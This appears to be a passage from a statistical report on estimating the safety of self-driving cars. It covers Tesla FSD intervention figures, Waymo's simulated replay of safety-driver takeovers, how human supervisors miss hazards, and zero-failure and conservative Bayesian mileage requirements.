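The reweighting formula can also be used to check whether published figures are consistent. In January 2025 Fortune reported a city-only figure from Martinez of 40 miles per critical intervention, and a few weeks later Electrek reported 489 miles for all roads. Both figures can be right only if volunteers drove more than 90 percent of their miles on highways, even if the software needed no critical interventions there. Highways accounted for 64 percent of miles across Tesla's fleet that quarter. Either the volunteers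 drove an unusual mix of roads or the two figures counted different events.

One of the tracker's measures depends on the unit of distance. It subtracts the number of disengagements from the number of miles and presents the result as the percentage of distance driven without any disengagement, which assumes that each disengagement affects exactly one mile. One disengagement in 50 miles gives 98 percent, but the same drive measured in kilometers would give 98.8 percent.

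### The apparent collapse in version 14

The tracker eventually showed about 9,300 miles per critical disengagement for version 14.1, which Tesla began releasing in October 2025, but only about 1,600 for version 14.2. Critics of Tesla took the drop as a collapse in safety.

A more innocent explanation is that the figure fell because more people were driving in more places. Tesla gave version 14.1 to a small early-access group, then offered 14.2 as a free trial to North American owners of cars with its newer hardware. Sparse data from a few enthusiasts on familiar roads may have made the earlier figure look better than it should have. The tracker's data support part of this explanation.

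The share of drives with a critical disengagement rose from 0.2 to 1.1 percent, a factor of about five, which matches the fall in miles per critical disengagement. The share of drives without one barely moved, from 99.8 to 98.9 percent, but this is the same change and does not contradict that fall. A shift from highways to city streets does not explain the fall, because city driving alone shows a similar drop, from 4,109 miles per critical disengagement to 696.

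Sparse early data do not fully explain the peak of 9,300 miles per critical disengagement. According to Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14 disappoints with hallucinations, brake stabbing, and speeding*, the figure in the month of release was 732 miles, based on just over 4,000 miles of driving, which implies about six critical disengagements. If all six stayed in the record for version 14.1, volunteers must have driven at least 55,000 miles on it to reach the peak. Six events over that distance give a 95% interval of about 4,300 to 25,000 miles per event, well above the later figure of 1,600.

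However, some of the six may be missing from the headline figure. The tracker can exclude volunteers with less than 50 miles. Excluding them cuts the share of drives with a critical disengagement from 0.6 percent to 0.2 percent for version 14.1 but makes no difference for 14.2. The peak of 9,300 miles appears to leave them out, because it fits the lower share at an ordinary drive length of about 18 miles. At the same length, the higher share would give roughly 3,000 miles per event. With everyone included, the figure therefore fell by about half, from around 3,000 to 1,600, instead of by more than 80 percent.

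It isn't clear whether to count drivers with few miles. Someone who logs a single bad drive and never returns makes the software look worse than it is, but excluding these drivers also removes people who gave up on the software after it frightened them.

Comparing the same people on both versions is more convincing. Seventeen volunteers had usable records for versions 13 and 14, and 12 of them did at least as well on 14. That is mild evidence that version 14 as a whole was no worse than 13. But the comparison combines 14.1 with 14.2, so it cannot show whether the software got worse between them. That would require comparing the same drivers on the same routes before and after the update to 14.2.

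The peak was probably not a good estimate of how version 14.1 performed for most owners, and the drop was smaller than it looked. Version 14.2 may still have been somewhat worse than 14.1. Even after the drop, the figure for 14.2 was more than four times the previous summer's 340 miles, though the two figures came from different groups of people.

### Tesla's shift from highways to cities

A system's exposure to different types of road can change considerably in two years. According to Tesla's mileage data for North America, highways accounted for 73.2 percent of FSD miles in cars with its newer hardware in the first quarter of 2024 and 61.6 percent in the last quarter of 2025. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, found that the shift continued, with non-highway driving rising from 36 percent of the miles in Tesla's November 2025 safety report to 42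 percent in its October 2026 report.

Tesla attributes the change between 2024 and 2025 to the release of version 13, which suggests that owners used the system in harder places as it got better. In that case, a crude rate understates the improvement. With the rates from the earlier example, one intervention per 20,000 highway miles and one per 2,000 elsewhere, the shift away from highways would have cut the average from about 5,900 miles per intervention to 4,500. The software would have had to improve by about 30 percent to keep the average from falling.

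FSD's mix of driving still differs from ordinary driving. When people drove Teslas with active safety features by hand in 2025, only about 46 percent of their miles were on highways, and 11.3 percent were on small local roads, compared with 4.3 percent of FSD miles. With about 46 percent of its miles on highways, the system in the example would average about 3,400 miles per intervention. Anyone claiming that FSD could take over all of an owner's driving would have to base the estimate on this ordinary mix, including the snowy mornings and awkward junctions that owners now handle themselves.

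Tesla reports collision rates separately by road type, which removes the largest differences in the mix of driving. Its comparison with the average American driver is less reliable. Government crash and mileage data have no comparable split between highways and other roads, so Tesla used the split from its own manually driven cars. The comparison therefore depends on other drivers' crashes being split between highways and other roads in the same proportions as Tesla owners' crashes.

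## Estimating what would have happened without the supervisor

Suppose a company has counted its takeovers honestly and divided them by the right mix of miles. To estimate how often its cars would crash on their own, it still has to work out how many of those takeovers prevented harm.

### The basic identity

Whenever a car in a supervised trial is heading for harm, one of two things happens. Either the supervisor steps in and prevents the harm, or the supervisor misses the danger or reacts too late and the harm occurs. Without a supervisor, both kinds of event would have ended in harm, so the unsupervised harm rate is their sum:

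H = I × p + m

Here H is the unsupervised harm rate, I is the number of interventions per mile, p is the share of interventions that would have ended in harm if nobody had stepped in, and m is the rate of harm that supervisors failed to prevent.

For example, if supervisors intervene 50 times in a million miles, and 4 percent of those interventions prevent harm, then they prevent 2 harmful events. If one crash also happens despite the supervisor, the cars would have had an estimated 3 harmful events on their own. That estimate would be 2 if 2 percent of interventions prevented harm, and 5 if 8 percent did.

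The identity assumes that supervisors cause no harm themselves, but sometimes they do. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* (2026) reports that a driver in Texas fully pressed the accelerator, which overrode Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system. The car crashed into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. An analyst estimating what the system would do alone should leave such a crash out of m.

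Other cases are harder to classify. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) describes a Waymo prototype that decided to yield to a pedestrian at an intersection but did not stop. The test driver took over as a precaution and braked, and a car changing lanes behind the prototype rear-ended it. Without the takeover, the prototype might have hit the pedestrian, stopped in time, or been in the same rear-end crash. If the one crash in the million-mile example was of this kind, the answer could be 2 instead of 3.

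The analyst must also avoid counting an event twice. A driver who brakes late may turn a serious crash into a mild one, so the same event is both an intervention and a crash. It should count once, at the severity it would have had if the driver had not braked.

Handovers that the car starts need separate treatment. With nobody in the driver's seat, a car that detects a failed sensor would try to stop somewhere safe rather than drive on, so p for that event is the chance that the stop goes wrong.

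### Replaying a takeover in simulation

A diagnostic system can run in a silent trial, giving advice that nobody acts on, but a test car has to act. Developers therefore estimate p by recreating the event on a computer and deleting the takeover. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, explain how Waymo does this:

1. The simulator starts from the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover. It feeds the recorded sensor data to the driving software and calculates where the car would have gone.
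2. It checks whether the simulated car ever overlaps with the recorded position of another road user.
3. If it does, a model of how people brake and swerve to avoid collisions replaces that road user's recorded movements.
4. If the two still touch, Waymo estimates the severity from the impact speed, the angle and what the car hit.

The third step is needed because other people would have reacted to a different maneuver. In Waymo's example, a car slows for a pedestrian on the sidewalk. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again. In the replay, the car keeps slowing and the vehicle behind drives through it, because that vehicle never had to brake in real life. Its driver would probably have braked if the car had kept slowing.

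This procedure can only remove collisions that the second step finds, not add any that it misses. Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of the car, the safety driver brakes and honks, and the pedestrian jumps back. Without the horn, the pedestrian might have kept walking, but the recording contains the jump, so the simulated car may pass without touching anyone.

The result also depends heavily on the model of human behavior. For its 2020 results, Waymo used models that give one fixed response to each situation, although real drivers differ in how quickly they react. Suppose that each of 100 replayed events ends in a collision unless the driver behind brakes within 1.5 seconds, and that one driver in ten takes longer. A model in which everyone brakes after one second predicts no collisions, but the best estimate is ten. Schwall and colleagues suggest assigning probabilities to a range of possible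 outcomes for each event, which would fix this but add complexity.

A simulation can hide the danger entirely if its simulated people are too good at avoiding collisions. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) describes a simulation in which a leading car brakes and a following car reacts according to a standard model of driver behavior. With the model's default settings there were no collisions, because the follower kept a very large gap. The researchers then varied the followers' driving from timid to aggressive. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) starts from real crashes instead and aims to reproduce how people respond and brake just before impact.

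Developers can check a simulation's assumptions about the car more easily than its assumptions about people. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company uses closed-course tests to confirm its assumptions about the car's performance. It can't stage large numbers of inattentive drivers on a test course, so it relies on recordings of ordinary driving and on research into braking times.

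Few public checks compare replayed takeovers with real outcomes. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano) describes a related method. Waymo tests its software in conflicts that other road users start, using a virtual platform calibrated to years of collected data. The calibration is some evidence that the platform represents the car well, but it does not show whether the car would have crashed in the particular cases where a driver took over.

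### Grading by experts

People can also watch the video of a takeover and judge how likely harm would have been without it. They can start by setting aside takeovers that had nothing to do with danger. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers using driver assistance in ordinary cars. After screening and manual review, they kept 6,206 that happened while the car was staying in its lane or following traffic. In many of the others, the driver had taken over to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light.

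Video can also reveal errors in the recorded signals that a replay would repeat. Wang and Zhou had reviewers examine 749 takeovers with signs of danger, such as a very small safety margin or hard braking. In 323 of them, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of those, the vehicle visible in the video was missing from the recorded signals, appeared in them late, or did not match them. A simulator that takes the positions of other road users from such signals can let the car drive through the position of a real vehicle and report no contact.

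A grader who knows that the driver took over may see danger in an ordinary scene, and an engineer who knows the software well may trust it too much. Two people could grade each event separately, and the company could simulate the events they disagree on. Their grades should be probabilities, since p is an average and many events will be neither clearly harmless nor clearly dangerous.

### Waymo's results from 2020

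Schwall and colleagues applied replay to a year of testing. In 2019 Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles with trained operators in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, on roads with speed limits of up to 45 miles per hour. The data also include 65,000 miles driven with no human driver between January 2019 and September 2020. Waymo counted every contact with a person or object, even a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car.

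Waymo recorded 20 actual contacts, and another 27 disengagements ended in contact when Waymo replayed them in simulation. In two of the actual contacts, the operator had taken over first, and the simulated impact without the takeover was moderately worse. Waymo listed those two under their simulated outcomes, which gives 18 actual and 29 simulated events.

| Type of event | Actual | Simulated | Airbag deployed or expected to |
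|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian or cyclist runs into the stopped car | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Another vehicle reverses into the car | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| Angled, as when vehicles cross or turn | 1 | 14 | 5 |
| **Total** | **18** | **29** | **8** |

Waymo expected no injury in 30 of the 47 events (14 actual and 16 simulated). The other 17 had at least a 10 percent chance of causing a minor injury or worse. Nine of these (1 actual, 8 simulated) were too mild to set off an airbag, and eight (3 actual, 5 simulated) were severe enough to set one off in at least one vehicle. None reached the two higher severity classes, although the worst simulated crash came close. In that crash, a driver turned left across the path of the Waymo car, which braked but slowed by only 12 miles per hour before the impact.

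The cars actually touched something about once every 300,000 miles. Including the simulated contacts, the rate is about once every 130,000 miles, so the operators' presence had made the cars look more than twice as good at avoiding contact as they were.

The operators also changed which kinds of crash appeared in the record. Most of the actual contacts were rear-end crashes, usually with another driver running into a Waymo car that was stopped or moving slowly, which an operator can do little to prevent. But an operator who sees a truck running a stop sign can often get out of the way, so 14 of the 15 angled crashes happened only in simulation. Someone who looked only at the actual contacts would have missed those 14, even though angled crashes produced most of the airbag events.

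Nearly all of the 47 events involved a mistake or traffic violation by someone else. The unsupervised harm rate still includes them, because passengers can get hurt no matter who is at fault.

Some of the simulated events depend on guesses about what people would have done. In the head-on case, another vehicle was coming the wrong way down the Waymo car's lane late at night. The simulated Waymo car stopped, but Waymo assumed that the other driver was badly impaired or tired and would not swerve, so the simulation produced a collision at 29 miles per hour. If Waymo had assumed that the driver would swerve in time, it would have counted seven airbag events instead of eight.

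The 65,000 driverless miles allow a small check on the estimate. The supervised miles produced 46 actual and simulated contacts, and the same rate would produce about 0.5 contacts in the driverless miles, where one occurred. This is consistent with the estimate but supports it only very weakly, and Waymo chose the end date of the period to include this crash.

Waymo calls the simulated outcomes informative but not definitive. Its paper covers only contacts, so it would leave out a car that blocked a fire engine without touching it. Waymo also concludes that 6.1 million miles are too few to estimate the rate of serious crashes meaningfully. Even for the eight airbag events, the 95% interval for the rate runs from about one in 390,000 miles to one in 1.8 million, without allowing for simulation error.

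### The origin of the 2 to 8 percent range

In *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026) give a range for p, writing that about 2 to 8 percent of "critical disengagement events" would end in a collision without human intervention. They attribute this to "industry estimates" based on replay data that Waymo disclosed, but do not say who made the estimates or how many events they covered. They cite a 2023 "Waymo safety report" and link to the company's general safety page. The range is useful for showing how much the answer depends on p, as in the example of 50 interventions, but it is not a measurement.

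The share is much lower in Schwall and colleagues' data. In Waymo's simulations, more than 99.9 percent of disengagements led to no contact, so p was below 0.1 percent. Since there were 27 simulated contacts, there must have been at least 27,000 disengagements, or about one every 230 miles.

The two figures may still be compatible, because Waymo's paper counts every switch out of automated mode, including the many that had nothing to do with safety. If only 675 of the 27,000 switches were made for safety reasons, and all 27 simulated contacts were among them, p for that group would be 4 percent. The number of prevented contacts would still be 27, so p is meaningful only alongside the definition of an intervention used to calculate it.

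Chen and colleagues apply their share of critical events to Waymo's reported rate of one disengagement per 60,000 miles, and estimate one potential accident every 750,000 to 3 million miles. This mixes two definitions unless every reported disengagement was critical. It also omits m, the crashes that happen despite the driver. In Waymo's 2019 data, actual contacts alone occurred about once every 300,000 miles, though most were too minor to count as accidents in ordinary crash statistics.

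The 60,000 figure may be wrong. Chen and colleagues' table lists 7,139,492 test miles for Waymo in 2023, and their text cites a separate study of 7.14 million miles of Waymo's driverless passenger service. Driverless miles do not belong in a disengagement rate, so Chen and colleagues may have used the wrong mileage.

### How supervisors err

The supervisor in effect measures dangerous behavior by the car, but can raise false alarms, miss some of that behavior or respond to it late.

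A false alarm, or needless takeover, raises I and lowers p, but their product stays the same if the false alarms are identified correctly. The more false alarms there are, the more accurate the replay has to be. If Waymo's simulations had missed a contact in one of every thousand of its 27,000 disengagements, there would have been about 27 more contacts, doubling the count. If they had wrongly found a contact in one of every thousand harmless disengagements, those errors would have been enough to produce all the contacts the replay found.

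Drivers may take over even when the car is safe, because it drives differently from how they would. Wang and Zhou fitted a model of how people brake after taking over, then used it to predict how a person would have driven just before the takeover. A takeover was more likely when the assisted car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster, relative to the gap, than the model predicted. Adding this difference to a statistical model that already included the closing speed and the gap improved its predictions only slightly, so the difference explains only a small part of why drivers step in.

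Missed hazards are more serious. In May 2026 NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into Avride, which supplies robotaxis to Uber, after 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin with the automated system engaged. Safety monitors were supervising the cars, but *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* (Jones, 2026) reports that only one case mentioned a monitor trying to intervene. In some crashes other drivers turned into the taxis, perhaps too suddenly for anyone to react. Other crashes involved stationary objects, including a dumpster.

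NHTSA's later *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* records 21 incidents. It describes software that could steer inaccurately "with high confidence", so the monitors had to notice its mistakes unaided. These crashes show that monitors can miss hazards, but not how often, because nobody has published how many crashes Avride's monitors prevented.

As a rough estimate, Waymo's operators prevented or softened 27 of 31 contacts, or 87 percent, excluding rear-end crashes and assuming the simulations are right. The operators had good driving records and special training, and they worked under strict phone rules and continual monitoring for drowsiness. A car owner supervising a driver-assistance system on the way to work would probably do worse.

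Slow reactions make it harder to tell which crashes to attribute to the system. Wang and Zhou measured time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5 percent of these, time to collision reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

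Danger therefore often peaks after the human has taken control. If a company counts a crash one second after a takeover as manual driving, its estimate of m will be too low. It would do better to review every crash in, say, the ten seconds after a takeover to see whether the system created the situation.

### Why a better car can have a worse supervisor

Banerjee and colleagues analyzed the reports that companies filed with California for September 2014 to November 2016, which cover 144 cars, about 1.1 million automated miles, 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents. There was one accident for every 127 disengagements, but this ratio of 0.8 percent does not estimate p, because it counts accidents that happened anyway rather than those that takeovers prevented.

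Some companies also reported reaction times, which California defined as the time between the car alerting the driver to a failure and the driver taking control. The average was 0.85 seconds, close to the 0.82 seconds that an earlier study found for braking in ordinary test vehicles. A few were much longer, including one of nearly four hours from Volkswagen, which Banerjee and colleagues suspect was a recording error.

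Drivers' reaction times rose as companies accumulated miles, while disengagements per mile fell. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that drivers become less alert as the system improves. The evidence is suggestive but weak. The correlation between miles and reaction time was 0.19 for Waymo and 0.11 for Mercedes-Benz, so mileage accounted for only about 4 percent and 1 percent of the variation. Later alerts may also have been less urgent, giving drivers less reason to hurry. The measure also covers only events in which the car raised an alarm, so it doesn't show how quickly drivers noticed mistakes the software missed.

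Still, the mechanism is plausible, because it is hard to keep watching for something that rarely happens. At Zoox's 2025 rate of one reported disengagement per 60,682 miles, a test driver covering 100 miles a day would go about 600 working days, or more than two years, between reported disengagements. Drivers also take over for reasons that companies do not report, so they get more practice than this suggests, but little of it involves real danger.

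Experiments on attention usually give participants an easier task than a safety driver has on an uneventful drive. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) put drivers in a simulated car that, without warning, followed a path toward a collision with a motorcycle, and they had to notice and intervene. The failure occurred in every automated trial, so participants could learn to expect it.

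Many other experiments give drivers an explicit request to take over. Wang and Zhou cite a study by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to respond in non-critical situations. Anyone who assumes that all supervisors react in 0.85 seconds would badly overestimate how much harm the slower ones prevent.

A drop in interventions can look like progress when the supervisor is just paying less attention. Suppose a car would crash 3 times in a million miles without a supervisor. An alert supervisor prevents 2 of these crashes and takes over needlessly 48 times, for 50 interventions and one crash. The next year the car would again crash 3 times without a supervisor, but a bored supervisor prevents only 1 crash and takes over needlessly 24 times. Interventions fall from 50 to 25 even though crashes rise from 1 to 2.

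The car has not improved, although its intervention rate looks twice as good. The crashes would probably not reveal this, because two or more would occur by chance about a quarter of the time even if the average were still one per million miles. The full identity gives 3 harmful events in both years, but an analyst who looks only at the prevented harms would see them fall from 2 to 1.

A company can look for this problem in its own logs by searching the miles without takeovers for near misses in which the driver should have acted, and by tracking how much time was left before a collision when drivers did step in. If takeovers become rarer and later, the drivers may be paying less attention, or the car may have learned to handle everything except sudden dangers, which leave any driver little time. To find out which, the company could put its drivers in a simulator with rare, unannounced failures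 and see how many they catch.

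## How much trial experience supports a claim of readiness

Suppose a company's cars drive 100,000 miles without a crash, and the company replays every takeover and finds that none prevented harm. The estimated unsupervised harm rate is then zero, but 100,000 miles is too short a distance to justify believing that estimate. The company can still calculate an upper limit, the highest harm rate that could plausibly have produced this record.

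### The zero-failure test

If harmful events follow the Poisson model at a rate of λ per mile, the probability of none in M miles is e^(−λM). The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. To find the limit at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5 percent and solve for the rate:

e^(−λM) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / M ≈ 3 / M

The *zero-failure test* sets an upper limit on the event rate when a trial records no events. After 100,000 miles without an event, the 95 percent confidence limit is about three events per 100,000 miles, or one every 33,000. If the true rate were above that limit, a record with no events would occur less than 5 percent of the time. The probability that the true rate is below the limit isn't necessarily 95 percent, because it also depends on how safe the car seemed before the test.

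A supervised trial with no recorded harm puts an upper limit on the unsupervised harm rate only if no takeover prevented harm. If the company can't rule out that a few takeovers did, it can't assume the system would have caused zero harm unsupervised.

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied the test to fatalities. They used the 2013 US rate for human drivers, which was 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance self-driving cars would have to cover without a fatality to show that they are at least as safe.

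Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271.3 million miles by June 2026. All the companies testing in California drove about 9 million test miles combined in the latest reporting year, and at that rate they would need about 30 years to match Waymo's total. Waymo reached it only because it had already removed the drivers, so evidence on this scale comes too late to inform the decision to remove them.

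Showing that a car is slightly better than human drivers takes even more driving. For a car with a fatality rate 20 percent below the human one, the RAND calculation gives 4.97 billion miles. Even this safer car would have about 43 fatalities over that distance.

### Choosing the limit and the human benchmark

Crashes are much more common than deaths, so a limit on crashes takes less driving to test. Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, gives a human rate of about one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, or one every 200,000 after adjusting for unreported crashes. A company would need 1.5 million miles without a crash to show that its cars match the first rate, and 600,000 to show that they match the second.

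Which of these two benchmarks to use should depend on which crashes the company counts. If its sensors record every scrape, the fair comparison is with all crashes by human drivers, including unreported ones. Comparing that count with police-reported crashes alone would make the car look worse than it is. The car would look better than it is if the company compared only its serious crashes with all human crashes.

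A low crash rate is also only indirect evidence about deaths. Human drivers have a fairly stable ratio of minor crashes to fatal ones, but the ratio for a self-driving car may be different. The car might almost never hit anything in a parking lot but very occasionally drive into a freeway construction zone at full speed.

The average human driver is a debatable standard because the average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, as well as night driving on rural highways, where many robotaxis never go. A regulator could reasonably ask for a car as safe as a sober, attentive driver on the same streets. The required mileage is inversely proportional to the fatality rate being demonstrated, so demonstrating one-tenth of the human rate would take 2.75 billion miles without a fatality.

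### Tesla's 380,000 miles

Tesla's head of AI said in July 2026 that the company's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). If that count is accurate, the test limits the rate of notable incidents to about one every 127,000 miles. This limit is too high to show that the robotaxis match either human crash benchmark.

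The limit is the highest crash rate consistent with the record, and the true rate could be far lower. But a human driver who averages one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles would have a 47 percent chance of matching the record by driving 380,000 miles without one.

Tesla did not define "notable" in the statement, and the definition matters. Jacobs reports that Tesla's robotaxis had nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, with safety monitors still on board. One was a collision with an animal at 27 miles per hour, and another happened in a parking lot. At that rate, the cars would have had about seven crashes in 380,000 miles, and the chance of none would have been about one in a thousand. Either the cars had become much safer or Tesla does not consider most such crashes notable, and we cannot tell which from the statement.

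Companies also choose when to announce a clean record. If a serious crash had happened in June, Tesla would presumably not have told investors in July about zero incidents. The 95% confidence applies when the company fixed the length of the test in advance. It is lower when the company would have published the figure only if it was good.

On September 3, Tesla announced that its unsupervised mileage had reached one million, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone*. If all of those miles had been free of incidents, the limit would be one incident every 334,000 miles, but the claim of zero incidents covered only the period up to July. In December, Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether this total included supervised driving, so it can't be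 used in the formula.

### California's mileage minimum

A company in California has to test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to run a commercial driverless service. Under the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for ordinary cars, 500,000 for heavy trucks and 10,000 for low-speed vehicles. The law firm Sidley's summary, *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*, says that no other state will require a specific number of test miles.

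Driving 50,000 miles without a failure only rules out harm rates above about one event every 17,000 miles. That limit is about 12 times the human crash rate, adjusted for unreported crashes. A car that crashed once every 20,000 miles, ten times as often as a human driver, would still have an 8 percent chance of driving 50,000 miles without a crash. Waymo's driverless fleet drives over four million miles a week, so it covers 50,000 miles in about two hours.

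Combining the phases gives 100,000 miles and an upper limit on the harm rate of one event every 33,000 miles, but only if the takeovers in the first phase prevented no harm. The evidence is weaker still for rare conditions. The California DMV wants the miles to cover the whole operating domain, but the mileage rule sets no minimum for each kind of road or weather. If 1 percent of 50,000 miles are in heavy rain, the company has only 500 miles from which to estimate the harm rate in rain, and the upper limit is one event every 167 miles.

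The mileage minimum is therefore a very weak statistical test of safety. The rules do not treat it as one, since they neither require a clean record nor set a maximum failure rate. The DMV approves a commercial service if it is satisfied that the cars do not pose an "unreasonable risk". The regulations do not define that term, as the law firm Covington points out. Most of the evidence has to come from the company's safety case. The minimum mainly ensures that a company has tried its cars on real roads, where the most obvious problems can appear.

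### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers usually know something about a car before it reaches public roads, from simulations, closed-course tests and checks of its backup systems. The zero-failure test doesn't use this information. Bayesian inference can include it by starting from a *prior*, which assigns a probability to every possible harm rate before the test, and updating it as test miles accumulate.

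Few people could justify a complete prior. An engineer may have good grounds for being 90 percent sure that a car meets its design goal, but no idea how to spread the other 10 percent over the worse failure rates. Analysts often pick a mathematically convenient curve, and when the data contain few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on that choice.

In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the analyst states only the beliefs that the evidence supports and then assumes the least favorable prior that fits them. Zhao and colleagues apply it to fatalities as follows:

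1. **State the partial prior.** The analyst names a design goal, ε, and the probability, θ, that the car meets it. In the main example, the goal is a fatality rate one hundredth of the human one, and θ is 90 percent. The analyst also names a floor, the lowest rate any car could have, because a tire can fail however good the software is. Zhao and colleagues set it at one fatality in a million billion miles.
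2. **Choose the claim to test.** Here it is that the car's fatality rate is no higher than the human rate, p.
3. **Find the least favorable prior.** For a clean record, this puts the whole 90 percent exactly at the design goal and the other 10 percent just above the human rate.
4. **Update on the clean miles.** After n miles without a fatality, the confidence that the rate is within the limit is at least

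θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

The two points in step 3 make a clean record least informative. If the 10 percent covered cars that had a fatality every thousand miles, a short test would rule them out. A car that only just misses the limit takes the longest to tell apart from a good one. Similarly, a car that only just meets its goal is slightly more likely to have a fatality than one that beats it, so a clean record is slightly weaker evidence for it. The analyst puts no probability between the goal and the limit, since cars there would satisfy the claim.

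The formula is easier to use with odds:

odds after the test = odds before × e^((p − ε)n)

A probability of 90 percent is odds of 9 to 1, and 95 percent is 19 to 1. Going from 90 to 95 percent therefore means multiplying the odds by about 2.1, which takes 69 million clean miles. Someone who gives the design goal a 10 percent chance starts at odds of 1 to 9 and has to multiply them by 171, which takes 476 million. Zhao and colleagues give these two results, and the other two rows in the table follow from the same formula.

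| Prior confidence in the design goal | Fatality-free miles for 95% confidence in matching human drivers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

At even odds, the requirement is nearly the same as RAND's 275 million miles. A strong prior cuts it by three quarters, and a weak one raises it well above RAND's figure. The method protects against unjustified assumptions about the shape of the prior, but it does not protect against setting θ too high. In the last row, someone who is already 95 percent sure that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver needs no road test to be 95 percent sure that it is at least as safe.

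With the partial prior, a company also cannot support a claim that its cars' fatality rate is below the design goal, however many clean miles they drive, because the prior doesn't distinguish cars that beat the goal from cars that only meet it. Claims just above the goal require many clean miles too. Showing a rate of 1.2 fatalities per 10 billion miles, against a goal of 1.09, takes about 68 billion clean miles even with a 90 percent prior, whereas the zero-failure test would need 25 billion.

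The required mileage becomes manageable when the limit on the failure rate is looser. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of vehicles that inspect offshore rigs. With a goal of one failure per 10,000 miles, a limit of one per 1,000 and 90 percent prior confidence, about 830 failure-free miles are enough, compared with about 3,000 for the zero-failure test.

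The least favorable prior depends on the question. The two-point prior above is the worst case for confidence that the rate is below a limit, but not for the expected number of deaths. The worst case for expected deaths puts the 10 percent at a different rate, which changes with the mileage. In the main example, reusing the two-point prior after 476 million clean miles would underestimate the worst-case expected fatality rate by about 40 percent.

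### Where a prior could come from

Zhao and colleagues are most hopeful about safety subsystems that do not use machine learning. For example, a simple backup system might detect trouble and bring the car to a safe stop. Engineers can check it with established methods, which they cannot do for a large neural network. Among earlier systems that passed the same checks, the share that later proved free of dangerous faults would give a starting value for θ. The analyst should lower this value somewhat to allow for doubts about the comparison, and could raise it after long failure-free simulations.

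This works best when the backup system can prevent nearly every serious crash. If it can respond to a failed sensor but not to a wrong prediction, evidence that it works correctly supports only a modest θ for the whole car.

The record of earlier systems is also thin. To justify 90 percent confidence that a car's fatality rate is a hundred times lower than that of human drivers, an analyst would ideally have a list of similar cars that passed the same checks, and 90 percent of those cars would have turned out to be that safe. No such list exists, because no company has driven far enough to demonstrate a rate that low. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that finding support for such strong priors needs more research.

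A forecast from a trend in past failures could also serve as a prior, if similar forecasts had proved accurate at the same level of confidence. The evidence for any prior must be separate from the test miles. An engineer who becomes 90 percent confident because the car has done well on the road can't count the same miles again in the formula.

### What one failure changes

If a fatality occurs during the test, the zero-failure calculation no longer applies. A similar Poisson calculation allowing for one fatality raises RAND's requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million. The conservative Bayesian requirement rises much more, from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion, using Zhao and colleagues' formula with 90 percent prior confidence.

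The jump is so large because the least favorable prior changes. With no fatalities, the worst case was a good car that only just met its goal. After a fatality, it is a good car whose fatality rate is at the floor of one in a million billion miles. A car that safe would almost never have had the fatality, so the death is very strong evidence that the car is in the bad group, and it takes a long clean record to restore confidence.

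The result therefore depends on the floor, which had no effect before. If the floor were one fatality in a trillion miles, the requirement would be about 920 million miles instead of 1.56 billion. Nobody knows the floor to within a factor of a thousand, so the figure after a fatality is much less reliable than the 69 million.

The method can also become implausibly strict when there are many failures. After 43 fatalities, it requires 78.9 billion miles to support a claim that the rate is no higher than 8.72 fatalities per billion miles, while a standard Bayesian analysis that starts with every rate equally likely requires 6.4 billion. At 78.9 billion miles, the observed rate would be one-sixteenth of the limit, and most statisticians would have been convinced long before then. Conservative inference is most useful for records with few or no failures, where the choice of prior matters most.

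After a fatality, a company may blame bad luck and ask to continue testing the same car. A regulator can then use the formula to calculate how many more miles to require. More often, the company will change the software, and the regulator will have to judge how much the old miles show about the new version's safety.

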